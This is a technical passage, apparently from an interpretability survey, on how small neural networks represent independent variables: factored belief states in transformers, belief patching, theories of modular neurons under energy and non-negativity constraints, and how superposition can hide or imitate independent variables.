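The main experiment used a loop between a three-state version of Mess3 and fractal2, a simpler machine with two states. Each machine received a symbol that selected one of several settings for its probabilities. Every pair of symbols had its own token, and the sequences were eight tokens long. The transformers had four layers and a residual stream of 120 dimensions, more than enough for either code.

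After training, linear maps from the final layer recovered the belief states for both machines with an R² of at least 0.992 on held-out sequences. Maps fitted to belief states from shuffled sequences explained almost none of the variance, so the high R² was not due to flexible fitting.

However, in the loop with the machines in the opposite order, R² was already at least 0.83 before any training, and training raised it to at least 0.998. An untrained transformer still passes on information about the tokens it receives, and with such short sequences a few tokens determine much of the belief state. Most of the R² in that loop is therefore not evidence of learning. The probes also can't show that the network keeps the two belief states separate, because linear probes would recover both well even if the network encoded them jointly.

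### Editing one belief state

To test this, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the belief about one machine and left the other alone, a method they call belief patching. They first fitted a linear model that works in the opposite direction from a probe, predicting the final-layer vector h from the two belief states:

$$h \approx c + E_T\, b_T + E_U\, b_U$$

They then took a belief state $b'_T$ from another sequence and added $E_T(b'_T - b_T)$ to the vector at the last position. The target was the prediction that Bayes' rule gives for the new belief about T combined with the old belief about U. They measured the gap between a prediction and the target by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and scored each edit by the percentage of the unedited prediction's gap that it closed. An edit with no effect scores 0%, and one that moves the prediction further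 from the target has a negative score.

The edits closed about 98% of the gap for each machine. Partial edits, which moved the belief only some of the way towards its new value, closed between 81% and 99% of the gap to the corresponding intermediate prediction. Many of the edited combinations would never arise from a real sequence, so the network can't have memorised the right response to each one.

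Patching therefore adds evidence that probing can't provide. In a joint code, adding the same vector regardless of the belief about the other machine would generally miss the target, so the edits' success suggests that the final vector combines two contributions that can vary independently, and that the network's output depends on both.

The effect of the edits depended heavily on the choice of direction. When the researchers derived the edits from the probes instead, they sometimes had little effect. The directions for reading and changing a belief state were nearly orthogonal, with a mean overlap of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher who steered along a probe's direction could therefore wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the variable.

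The directions for editing different machines also overlapped, by 0.13 to 0.58. The two belief states thus have separate directions, but not the perpendicular ones that the factored world hypothesis would predict. When the researchers removed the overlapping part from each edit, the edits still closed at least 89.5% of the gap in every loop where patching had worked.

Patching was unreliable in loops with a third machine, sns, which has two states and emits one of its symbols only when it moves from one particular state to the other. In a loop of Mess3 followed by sns, edits closed 74% of the gap for Mess3 and 90% for sns. With the order reversed, they closed 69% of the gap for sns but widened the gap for Mess3 by 41%. After the overlap was removed, they closed 14% of the gap for Mess3, which suggests that editing the belief about Mess3 had damaged the code for sns. But similar overlaps did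 no harm in other loops, and the researchers don't know why these edits failed.

### The limits of an edit at the last layer

The edits changed the vector that Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call the readout. Only a final normalisation and the output weights come after this vector, so replacing all of it always has exactly the same effect on the prediction as replacing the whole input, whatever code the network uses. The informative result is that replacing one part of it changed one machine's contribution and preserved the other's.

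An edit at this point can't affect any later token, so Ehrlich and colleagues tested only the immediate prediction, not whether the other machine's code would also update normally afterwards. To test that, one could edit an earlier layer, let the network read more tokens, and compare its later predictions with those of an observer who started from the edited beliefs.

The log-probability of the next token is again a sum with one term for each machine, so patching the readout doesn't rule out that a network separates its factors only in time for the output layer. The same objection applies to the dimension counts of Shai and colleagues.

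Another common objection to patching has less force here. It concerns methods that train a direction to have a large effect on the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that in a small language model reading film reviews, patching one such direction moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole vector. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that a direction carries the variable. Ehrlich and colleagues avoided this problem because they fitted their directions to the activations, not to the effect, and an edit that overshot the target would have scored worse.

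The other objection comes from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Suppose one neuron tracks a variable but has no connection to the output, while another affects the output but normally never varies. Patching along the sum of the two neurons' directions transfers the variation from the first neuron to the second. The output then changes as expected, but through a route the network doesn't normally use. In the linear model Ehrlich and colleagues fitted, a direction that never varies would have no weight, so their edits would leave it unchanged.

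### Longer chains of agents

A factored code saves more dimensions as the number of machines grows. Ehrlich and colleagues tested this with a process modelled on the game of telephone, in which a memoryless central hub passes each agent's signal to another agent. Each agent was a version of Mess3 with three states and three possible signals, so its state and unread signal together had nine combinations. For N agents, a factored code needs 8N dimensions and a joint code needs 9^N − 1, which is 16 against 80 for two agents and 40 against 59,048 for five.

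The researchers counted the principal components needed for 95% of the variance in the final layer, then made the same count for the exact belief states written in each code. For three, four and five agents, the networks came within one component of the factored code. The joint code would have needed 19, 52 and 124 components, between 2.5 and 11 times as many. (The counts are lower than the full dimensions because the belief states vary very little in some directions. They also can't detect features in superposition, as Ehrlich and colleagues acknowledge.)

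The networks' limited width weakens this evidence of a preference for factoring. A residual stream of 120 dimensions can't hold the full joint code for three or more agents, and for five agents it can't hold the part that accounts for 95% of the variance. For three agents, widths of 60 and 240 gave similar counts, but 240 is far below the 728 dimensions of the full joint code. However, the three-agent network had plenty of room for the 19 components that carry most of the joint code's variance, and it used fewer.

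### What happens when a signal is hidden

All these results assume that the observer sees every signal. Suppose instead that the observer reads only Ann's messages, and Ben has just sent either a friendly message, which left both of them cheerful, or a hostile one, which left both of them gloomy. If the two are equally likely, Ann is cheerful with probability one half, and so is Ben. But their moods are certain to match, and separate records of each mood would lose that fact. The same happens with separate records of the switch and the latch after a click that could have come from either.

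To calculate what follows from Ann's reply y alone, the observer has to add up the cases for every message x that Ben might have sent:

$$W^{(y)} = \sum_x V^{(xy)} = \sum_x T^{(y|x)} \otimes \mathcal{U}^{(x|y)}$$

Each term is a tensor product, but the sum of the terms usually isn't. In the example, one term makes both moods cheerful and the other makes both gloomy, and no single pair of separate updates has the same result. Each further hidden message with two possible values can double the number of terms, so after ten such messages the belief state is a weighted sum of up to 1,024 products. The observer needs a more complicated summary even though it receives less information. Ehrlich and colleagues call hiding messages in this way coarse-graining.

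Hiding a signal doesn't always have this effect. If Ann ignored Ben's messages, her matrix would be the same for every x, and the sum would reduce to the single tensor product $T^{(y)} \otimes \sum_x \mathcal{U}^{(x|y)}$. Boyd and colleagues give a general rule that, in networks without feedback, one can drop the outputs and memories of a group of transducers if no remaining transducer reads those outputs. In their Mars rover example, a model that only has to predict where the rover goes on a sunny day can leave out the weather, the battery and the temperature. Hiding a signal causes problems when it connects components that the observer still has to track.

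Ehrlich and colleagues designed a loop of two machines to show the effect. Each machine had five states, and the symbol it received selected one of three ways to rearrange them, with some noise. The symbol it sent out indicated, also with noise, which of three groups its new state belonged to. An observer could therefore never be sure of a machine's state or work out a hidden symbol from the visible one. For one version of this loop, they calculated that capturing 95% of the variance in the exact belief states takes 8 dimensions when both symbols are visible, but 22 when either is hidden.

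They then trained transformers on five random versions of the loop. For each version, one network received both symbols, one received only x and one received only y. All 15 networks predicted their own data almost as well as possible. The networks that received both symbols needed an average of 16 components to explain 95% of the variance (range 10 to 21), while those that received only one needed an average of 27 (range 12 to 42). In all ten comparisons between networks trained on the same version, the network that received one symbol needed more components than the network that received both, with differences of 2 to 21.

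The direction of the effect is clearer than its cause. There was no consistent difference at a threshold of 80% of the variance, so the extra components carry relatively little variance. The networks that saw both symbols used an average of 16 components, twice as many as the factored code needs. A joint code for the same data would need 23, so the average doesn't show which code the networks used. Ehrlich and colleagues suggest isolating the part of the activations that predicts the belief states before counting its dimensions.

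The comparison does help with the objection about the output layer. The correct scores span at most two dimensions for a network that sees one symbol and chooses among three tokens, and at most eight for a network that sees both symbols and chooses among nine. If the final layer held only these scores, hiding a symbol should have reduced the number of components. The number increased instead, so the final layer must hold more than the scores for the next token, although some of the extra information could be left over from calculations in earlier layers.

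### Consequences for text

Most of the variables behind a text are hidden in this sense. A reader sees the words, but not the writer's intentions, the events the writer left out or the conversations that led to the text. Many of these affect several other things that the reader has to infer. Suppose a reader can't yet tell whether a novel is set in Norway or Morocco. The country affects both the climate and the language the characters speak, so a mention of snow should change what the reader expects about the language. A reader who tracked climate and language independently would miss this connection.

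In *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, first published in 1998, Boyen and Koller (2013) studied systems whose variables affect one another directly. They observed that all the variables soon become correlated in the belief state unless the system consists of completely independent processes. In one of their examples, each variable affects only a few others, but all of them are correlated by the third time step. If text behaves similarly, exact conditional independence will be rare, and a network that predicts perfectly couldn't rely on fully separate belief states.

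But Boyen and Koller also showed that separate records can work well as an approximation. At every step, their method updates the belief state and replaces it with a product of independent parts. The errors stay bounded because the randomness in the process gradually reduces the effect of earlier states, and of earlier errors with them. If each replacement adds at most ε to the expected error and each random step removes at least a fraction γ of the existing error, the total expected error can't exceed ε/γ. The bound is tighter when the parts interact weakly. On two practical problems, the method was far faster than exact calculation and almost as accurate.

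A language model might therefore keep nearly separate records of variables that are only weakly connected given the words it has read, and use extra dimensions for the connections that matter most for prediction. The experiments on small transformers are consistent with this. When Shai and colleagues corrupted a small share of the tokens, their networks kept a factored code throughout training, even though that code lost some information. In the harder case, the loop with hidden symbols, each symbol rearranged all of the other machine's states, and the networks used more dimensions. Nobody has measured how strongly the hidden variables behind ordinary text are connected, so we don't know which of the two cases is closer to a pretrained model.

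Strong connections between factors would also change which edits make sense. In the novel, a researcher who changed the climate from Norwegian to Moroccan but not the language would create a combination that neither setting allows. Editing the country would change both, so the country may be the better candidate for a separate feature, even if probes can read the climate and the language accurately.

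## When training gives each variable its own neurons

A network can give every variable its own subspace without giving any variable its own neurons. In the turned square that can encode the light and the door, each variable has its own direction, but both neurons respond to both variables. Researchers often confuse the two properties, concluding that a network isn't modular because its neurons respond to several variables, or expecting separate neurons because they found separate subspaces. The nearly orthogonal subspaces in transformers trained on several hidden processes don't show whether each process has its own neurons.

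Saha and colleagues found networks that have one property without the other. They trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks from neuroscience, then compared responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with reporting which of two stimuli is stronger, two tasks that share no computation. They looked for double dissociations by removing groups of neurons or subspaces.

The result depended on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its input. With softplus, whose output is always positive, 74% of neurons specialised in one task, and removing groups of neurons gave a score of 0.59 on an index of double dissociation, where 0 means none. With tanh, whose output ranges from −1 to 1, only 30% of neurons specialised, and the score was 0.00. Searching for better groupings raised it only to 0.08. But the score for the tanh networks rose to 0.37 when Saha and colleagues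 allowed rotations and to 0.47 when they allowed more general linear maps, so these networks had fairly separate subspaces even though they lacked separate neurons.

### The cost of a mixed neuron

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, offer a theory of when each neuron should carry a single variable. They consider a linear network that receives some variables s, encodes them in neurons z and reconstructs them exactly:

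$$z = W_{\text{in}}s + b_{\text{in}}, \qquad s = W_{\text{out}}z + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad z \ge 0$$

Among all such networks, they look for the one with the lowest energy, defined as the average squared activity plus a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights. Both constraints come from biology, since neurons can't fire at negative rates and firing uses energy.

The penalty on the weights does not by itself favor separate neurons. Dorrell and colleagues prove that if the strength of each variable's encoding is fixed, this penalty is smallest when the encodings are orthogonal. The encodings are orthogonal in both the upright square and the turned square, so the choice between them depends on the activity.

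Suppose two variables average zero and are uncorrelated. A neuron that carries only s₁ needs a bias b₁ (a constant added to its activity) just large enough to keep s₁ + b₁ from becoming negative. A second neuron needs a bias b₂ for s₂, and a mixed neuron needs a bias b for the sum s₁ + s₂. With angle brackets for averages, the mixed neuron costs

$$\langle (s_1+s_2+b)^2\rangle = \langle s_1^2\rangle + \langle s_2^2\rangle + b^2$$

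and the two separate neurons cost

$$\langle (s_1+b_1)^2\rangle + \langle (s_2+b_2)^2\rangle = \langle s_1^2\rangle + \langle s_2^2\rangle + b_1^2 + b_2^2$$

The mixed neuron therefore uses less energy exactly when b² < b₁² + b₂². If both variables can reach their minimum at the same time, b has to be b₁ + b₂, whose square is always larger than b₁² + b₂². But if one variable is never near its minimum when the other is, a smaller b is enough, and mixing can save energy.

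A single mixed neuron can't determine both variables, so a complete mixed code needs at least two, such as one for the sum and one for the difference. Suppose a lamp can be off, dim or bright and a door can be closed, ajar or open, with each variable's positions written as −1, 0 and 1. If both are always at an extreme, and the four possible combinations are equally common, two separate neurons have a total average squared activity of 4. A sum neuron and a difference neuron, scaled to encode each variable equally strongly, have a total of 6. If instead exactly one variable is at an extreme while the other is at 0, and those four combinations are equally common, the total is 3 for the separate neurons and 2 for the mixed ones.

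### Range independence

The general condition covers any number of variables, including correlated ones. It involves comparing every possible mixed neuron with separate neurons that carry the same variables with the same weights. If the separate neurons always use less energy, each neuron in the optimal code carries at most one variable. If any mixed neuron uses less energy than its separate counterparts, the optimal code contains mixed neurons. Whether it does depends on the extremes of the variables and the correlations between them, but not on λ.

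The condition can also be stated geometrically. Each combination of values in the data can be plotted as a point. The optimal code uses separate neurons exactly when the smallest convex shape containing all the points also contains a certain ellipse, calculated from the minima and correlations. In both versions of the lamp and door example, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. It fits inside the square formed by the four combinations of extremes, but not inside the diamond formed by the other four.

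The optimal code therefore uses separate neurons whenever the variables are extreme-point independent, meaning that each pair of variables occurs in all four combinations of their extremes. Dorrell and colleagues call the broader idea range independence, where the range of one variable doesn't depend on the value of another. This is a much weaker requirement than statistical independence, which the earlier theory in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) relied on. Even if a light is almost always on when a door is open and off when the door is closed, the theory predicts separate neurons as long as the other two combinations sometimes occur.

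Rare combinations matter this much because the network has to reconstruct every one exactly. Dorrell and colleagues also trained a network that could make errors, using four data points at the corners of a square, one of which occurred only 1% of the time. The network kept the variables in separate neurons when errors were penalized heavily, but mixed them and reconstructed the data imperfectly when the penalty was small.

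### Tests in trained networks

In the linear case, removing a single critical data point switched the optimal code from separate to mixed neurons. Across many other datasets, the condition correctly predicted which would produce separate neurons, but a measure of statistical dependence did not.

Dorrell and colleagues also tested a nonlinear network on images of 9 × 9 pixels with one pixel lit. The network had to report which of nine blocks contained the pixel ("where") and its position within the block ("what"), as two numbers from 1 to 9. It had 25 hidden neurons with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, and training penalised both activity and weights. When all 81 combinations occurred equally often, the neurons divided into one group for "what" and another for "where". Without the non-negativity constraint and these penalties, networks still encoded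 both variables, but in neurons that responded to both.

The researchers then removed combinations from one corner of the 9 × 9 table of "what" and "where" values. Removing one combination had no effect, but removing more produced mixed neurons. Removing combinations along the diagonals, starting from the middle, didn't produce mixing, even when one was eventually removed from each corner. Repeating some combinations to make the variables correlated caused less mixing than removing enough combinations from a corner to create the same amount of statistical dependence.

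Two nonlinear autoencoders (networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it) showed the same pattern. One encoded three numbers, and the other encoded images generated from six known variables. The second is a looser test of the theory because its neurons were limited to ten values each but could be negative.

In recurrent networks, the variables were two waves of different frequencies. Dorrell and colleagues prove that a linear network should mix them if one frequency is a whole multiple of the other, and separate them if the ratio is irrational. For example, cos 2t = 2cos²t − 1, so cos 2t is at its maximum whenever cos t is at either extreme, and two of the four corners of their joint range are missing. For other ratios, such as 3 to 2, they prove separation only in special cases, but trained networks separated the waves. Nonlinear ReLU networks behaved the same way.

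They also trained ReLU networks to imitate small recurrent networks whose hidden states they could control. Correlation between the states barely reduced separation as long as the corners remained. Mixing developed gradually as the corners became rarer, and faster when they were removed.

In another simulation, a network tracked the positions of three objects, which were correlated but range independent, and each neuron carried the position of one object. To an observer who knew about only two of the objects, the neurons carrying the third would have seemed to mix those two. Some apparently mixed neurons in a language model might likewise carry a single variable that nobody has measured.

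### Automata with missing combinations

Dorrell and colleagues don't discuss automata, so what follows is an unpublished inference from their theory. Two automata can update independently even if some combinations of their states never occur.

Suppose a room has a light and a door and must never be dark, and an open door lets in daylight. Of the machine's four symbols, one only turns the light on, one only opens the door, one turns the light off and opens the door, and one turns the light on and closes the door. Each component's next state depends only on its own state and the symbol, so the machine has a parallel decomposition. But if the machine starts in "on, open", it never reaches "off, closed".

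When the four symbols are equally likely, the machine spends a third of its time in each of the other three states. The separate neurons with the lowest average squared activity are one that is active when the light is off and one that is active when the door is closed. If each has an activity of 2 when active, their average squared activities add up to 8/3. A mixed neuron whose weights have the same size but the opposite sign is active only in "on, open", so its average squared activity is 4/3. The optimal code therefore contains mixed neurons, even though the automaton splits perfectly.

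The light and the door still have their own directions in this code, because a linear network's hidden state is a constant plus one contribution from each variable. But a researcher can't combine them freely, because turning the light off while the door is closed would push the mixed neuron's activity to −2, which a non-negative network can't produce. So an edit can lead to an impossible hidden state even if the components update independently and have separate directions.

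Visiting every combination doesn't guarantee separate neurons either. The theory assumes that the variables arrive as inputs and that the network must output each of them linearly. A counter modulo 6 that uses the hexagon never has to output parity, so the theory doesn't predict parity neurons for it. The theory also doesn't identify the natural parts of an automaton. If the light and the door occur in all four combinations, so do the light and the XOR of light and door, and the predicted neurons depend on which pair the network has to output.

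### Mixed inputs, learning speed and wiring

In a deep network, earlier layers may already have mixed the variables that reach a given layer. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the theory to inputs that are linear mixtures of the variables. If two variables arrive along directions that aren't orthogonal, the weight penalty favours aligning their codes. This changes the ellipse in the geometric condition, so variables that would otherwise get separate neurons can end up mixed, and vice versa. Simulations confirmed both effects. For mixed inputs, range alone is therefore not enough to predict whether variables get separate neurons.

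The paper also proves that if the neurons' responses differ enough from one another, every optimal network contains the same neurons, though possibly in a different order. This follows from the non-negativity constraint, because any rotation of the code would make some activity negative. Without the constraint, a rotated code would also be optimal.

A network may not reach the lowest-energy code, though. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein et al., 2025) analysed how ReLU networks learn when training only reduces their errors. In one task, a network received an object and one of three contexts, and had to report the object's general properties and the ones specific to that context. The network behaved as if it had one shared pathway and three others that were each active in two contexts, rather than the obvious modular solution of a separate group of neurons for each context. Each of those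 three pathways also produced outputs for the wrong contexts, which the other pathways cancelled.

Jarvis and colleagues explain this by learning speed, since pathways shared by several contexts reduce the error fastest. The bias towards sharing grew stronger with more contexts and more hidden layers. This means that ReLU neurons alone don't ensure separation. The result is consistent with the theorem of Dorrell and colleagues, which describes the best code under an energy penalty, not how training proceeds.

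Penalising long connections is another way to encourage separate neurons for each variable. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, gave each neuron a position and penalised weights more heavily if they connected distant neurons. They trained small networks to move an agent around a grid and periodically swapped neurons' positions to shorten the connections. The networks developed a separate module for movement along each axis, with a moderate loss of performance. In the tasks with moving obstacles, a strong penalty made the modules fully independent. In a task with two keys, both modules kept using the input that identified the right key, because each needed it to choose a direction.

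### How far the theory fits transformers

Transformers only partly meet the theory's assumptions. Weight decay is a common counterpart of the weight penalty, but *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* notes that penalties on activity are less common in machine learning. In the original theory, the activity penalty determines whether neurons are separate or mixed.

Non-negativity doesn't hold throughout a transformer either. In the MLP layers, which process each position separately between the attention layers, neuron activity is non-negative if the activation function is ReLU. But language models such as OLMo, Llama and Gemma use gated neurons, according to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025). A gated neuron multiplies two numbers computed from its input, and the product can be negative.

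No activation function acts on individual coordinates of the residual stream, and their sign is unconstrained, so the theory gives no reason to expect a factor's subspace there to line up with single coordinates. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) likewise predicts special axes in the MLP and attention branches, but not in the residual stream.

Even without non-negativity, an activation function that acts on each neuron separately can make activations align with individual neurons. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested this with activation functions that act along other directions, and the activations clustered around those directions instead.

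Evidence from language models also suggests that MLP neurons are more meaningful units than coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looked for the smallest set of components that could account for a model's behaviour on four tasks. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the components were MLP neurons than when they were output coordinates. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined features from transcoders, networks that learn to imitate an MLP layer using few active features at a time. For many of these features, the activity of a single MLP neuron almost perfectly predicted when the feature was active. Both findings suggest that rotating the MLP activations would make the individual coordinates less meaningful, though they don't show that each neuron carries just one variable.

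Saha and colleagues' results for language models, by contrast, fit separate subspaces better than separate neurons. They learned to split the activations into one part for syntax and one for meaning, then checked which part was better at matching sentences with their paraphrases. When they could only sort coordinates into groups, the syntax part's accuracy was 16% lower than the meaning part's, in relative terms. When they could also rotate the activations, it was 67% lower. They measured similarity between sentences and did not remove either part to see what the model could still do, so this is weaker evidence than their double dissociations in recurrent networks.

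Individual coordinates of the residual stream may still be meaningful. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) found similar response patterns along single coordinates in independently trained models. This may be because a coordinate that receives most of its input from a few MLP neurons takes on their response patterns. If so, some variables could line up with single coordinates even though nothing in the residual stream itself favours giving each variable its own neuron.

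## How superposition can hide independent variables or imitate them

Representing variables in perpendicular subspaces takes at least one dimension per variable, just as giving them separate neurons takes at least one neuron per variable. A network with more variables than dimensions can therefore give each one a direction only by using superposition, in which some directions overlap. This can make independent variables look entangled. The main tool for undoing superposition can cause the opposite error, making a single indivisible state look like a set of separate features.

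### Directions that share a space

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a very small network. Its input x is a list of feature values, many of them zero. The network compresses this list into a shorter vector h and then tries to reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Each column $w_i$ of the matrix W is the direction of one feature. To read feature i, the network takes the dot product of h with $w_i$, adds a bias and replaces a negative result with zero. If another feature j has the value 1, it adds $w_i \cdot w_j$ to this dot product. This unwanted contribution is called interference, and it is zero only if the two directions are at right angles.

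Without a ReLU, storing more features than there are dimensions never helps the network, because the interference outweighs the benefit of the extra features. A ReLU removes negative interference, so two features that point away from each other do no harm as long as only one is on at a time. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference, although it weakens the true signal.

Whether the network makes use of this depends on sparsity, the share of the time that a feature is zero. Elhage and colleagues trained the network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always on, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it arranged all five as a pentagon. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out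 that the same overlap causes more error for a frequent feature, because it is active at the same time as other features on more inputs.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work out the smallest case in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two independent features, each on with probability p, share one dimension in opposite directions, so $h = f_1 - f_2$. The ReLU readouts are right unless both features are on, when h is 0 and both seem to be off. These readouts explain a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which is about 95% when p is 0.05. The best linear probe explains only half of that variance, however rare the features are. A researcher who relied on the linear probe might conclude that the network represented each feature only imprecisely.

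### Three variables in a plane

Take three variables that are each either on (1) or off (0), and give them directions of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. The dot product of any two directions is then −½, and the three directions add up to zero. The readout for the first variable, $w_1 \cdot h$, depends on the other two as follows:

| Other variables that are on | Readout if the first is on | Readout if the first is off |
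|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| One | ½ | −½ |
| Both | 0 | −1 |

A threshold of ¼ gives the right answer in five of these six situations, failing only when all three variables are on. By symmetry, the same threshold works for the other two variables, so the network recovers seven of the eight combinations. When all three variables are on, h is the zero vector, just as it is when all three are off. Shi and colleagues use the same arrangement to show that no decoder can tell these two combinations apart.

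How much this matters depends on how often the variables are on. If they are independent and each is on half the time, the network misreads one input in eight. If they are still independent but each is on 1% of the time, it misreads one in a million. All eight combinations can occur in both cases. Superposition therefore requires the combinations it confuses to be rare, but it doesn't require the variables to depend on one another.

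Six of the seven distinct points are the corners of a regular hexagon, as in the hexagon code for the counter modulo 6. In order around the hexagon, the corners represent variable 1 on, then 1 and 2, then 2, then 2 and 3, then 3, then 3 and 1. Someone who found these six points in a network that counts modulo 6 could describe them as three superposed variables, each on for three counts in a row. Each variable could be read without error using a threshold, but the variables would not be independent, because "all on" and "all off" would never occur.

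### How many combinations thresholds can separate

Three thresholds in a plane can produce at most seven combinations of answers. Each threshold divides the plane along a straight line, and the three answers are the same at every point in a region, so there can't be more combinations than regions. Two lines make at most four regions. A third line crosses the other two at no more than two points, so it passes through at most three of those regions and splits each in two, bringing the total to at most seven.

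The same argument works in any number of dimensions. N thresholds in d dimensions separate at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{N}{k}$$

combinations, where $\binom{N}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k things from N. If d is at least N, the sum is $2^N$, which is every combination. If d is smaller, the sum always falls short. For 20 variables in five dimensions it is 21,700, about 2% of the 1,048,576 combinations.

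If all those combinations were equally common, the network would misread at least one variable on 98% of inputs. But the sum is also the number of combinations in which at most d variables are on. If each of the 20 variables is independently on 5% of the time, only about one input in 3,000 has more than five on. In that case the count no longer rules out superposition, though it doesn't guarantee that five dimensions are enough.

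The limit applies to readouts that compare a weighted sum with a threshold, which is roughly what a neuron in the next layer does, and not to how much information can be stored. For example, the single number $4x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$ has a different value for each of the eight combinations of three binary variables. A threshold can read $x_1$ from it, but reading $x_3$ requires checking whether the number is odd, which takes more computation. Shi and colleagues note that finite width limits the number of distinct messages only if numerical precision is also limited.

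For some automata, this rules out superposition of the parts, though that is an inference from the count, not a published result. Suppose an automaton splits into N components with two states each, every symbol permutes the states, and random input can take the machine from any state to any other. In the long run, all $2^N$ combinations are equally common, as they are for the light and the door. A network that reads every component with a threshold and makes no errors therefore needs at least N dimensions. Superposition is more plausible for components that spend most of their time in one state, such as a flip-flop that a rare symbol sets and a common one resets.

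### Independent variables that look entangled

Three of the tests that researchers use to find separate variables can give wrong results when superposition occurs. Suppose the three variables in the plane are independent and rarely on.

A test of angles would show that every pair of directions overlaps, with a squared cosine of ¼ instead of the 0 expected for separate subspaces. Some overlap is unavoidable, because three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular. For n unit vectors in d dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a minimum of $n(n-d)/d$ for the sum of squared dot products over all ordered pairs of different vectors. For three directions in a plane the minimum is 1.5, which the 120-degree arrangement achieves.

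The same test can also be misleading in a wide network, because directions that look separate in pairs can still interfere badly as a group. A thousand directions in 100 dimensions can have an average squared overlap as low as 0.009, so almost every pair would pass as nearly perpendicular. But if 30 other variables are on and their contributions have random signs, the combined interference is typically about half as large as the signal from the variable being read.

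Directions can overlap even when a network has enough dimensions to keep them separate. The networks that Ehrlich and colleagues trained with interacting machines had far more dimensions than their belief states needed, but their editing directions still overlapped. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that most work on superposition has assumed sparse, uncorrelated features. Correlated features can help reconstruct one another, and according to Shi and colleagues' account of the paper's experiments, networks may then arrange them in clusters or circles.

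*From Approximation to Emergence* warns that editing one variable also disturbs the others. Suppose only the second variable is on and a researcher adds $w_1$ to switch on the first. The readout for the second variable falls from 1 to ½, which is still above the threshold. Adding $2w_1$ instead would lower it to 0 and switch the second variable off. If the code's directions were perpendicular, adding any multiple of $w_1$ would leave this readout unchanged. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the second variable depends on the first in the process that generated the data.

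The three variables vary equally in every direction of the plane, so counting principal components gives two, and neither component corresponds to a variable. The count would still be two with ten variables in the plane. A count close to the size of a factored code, like those from the transformers trained on five hidden processes, is therefore strong evidence against a joint code with many large components, but it doesn't rule out additional sparse variables in the same dimensions. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) makes a similar point about computation. Several mechanisms can produce a layer much narrower than the number of features, so a dimension count doesn't show which one the layer uses.

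### Computing with superposed variables

Storing variables in superposition is easier than computing with them, because a network that computes has to produce new values without interference corrupting them. Suppose a layer must work out, for every pair of variables, whether both are on. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024) in which each neuron receives a random selection of the variables and has a bias of −1, so it becomes active when at least two of its inputs are on. The average activation of the neurons that receive both variables in a pair then indicates whether both are on. Other pairs can activate the same neurons, but this interference mostly averages out if few variables are on.

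The theorem behind the construction holds only for very large networks. One version needs a width proportional to the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of variables, which for a million variables is about 25 billion. Adler and Shavit (2024), also covered in the survey, compared how many features a network can store with how many it can compute. The number of sparse yes-or-no features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width $m$. But for the families of tasks they studied, a network with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can compute at most about $m^2/\log m$ new features if it must be able to handle every task in the family.

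It is less clear whether training finds such solutions. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. The network did better than one that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the others, which suggested it was computing in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the set-up had added a mixture of the inputs to the target, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixture.

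Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixture and changed the training objective. Trained on squared errors, the network handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. Trained on errors raised to the fourth power, which penalises a few large errors more than many small ones, it spread its errors evenly over all the inputs. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron handled ten to twelve inputs. When the researchers moved one input's activity pattern onto the neurons of another, the largest output shifted to the one for the second input in every pair they tested. This is good evidence that a small trained network can compute in superposition, but only for one layer and with an objective chosen to encourage it. The network's outputs were also about a fifth too weak on average.

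A result can be readable even if training didn't put it there. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which trained a network on the task with pairs of variables, found a similar pattern of readouts when the first layer kept its random initial weights. If the directions are random enough, a weighted sum can approximate any yes-or-no function of the variables. A probe that recovers "the light is on and the door is open" may therefore have found a by-product of random weights that the rest of the network ignores.

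A layer can also have a low average error and still get at least one output wrong on most inputs. For example, a layer with a million outputs that gets one in 100,000 wrong makes about ten errors on a typical input. *The Ball and the Box* shows that this can happen even when the expected share of wrong outputs is below $10^{-21}$. If a network tracks an automaton, one such error can be enough to put it in the wrong state.

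### Interference under repeated updates

A recurrent network also has to keep its variables intact from step to step. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, trained recurrent networks to repeat each input after a delay of k steps. In a network whose recurrence is linear, with input weights $W_x$ and recurrent weights $W_h$, the hidden state is

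$$h_t = \sum_{s=0}^{t-1} W_h^{\,s}\, W_x\, x_{t-s}$$

An input that arrived $s$ steps ago therefore has the direction $W_h^{\,s} W_x$, which changes at every step. Even a single input variable is represented by overlapping directions in the hidden state, one for each possible number of steps since the input arrived. Sharma and colleagues call this temporal superposition.

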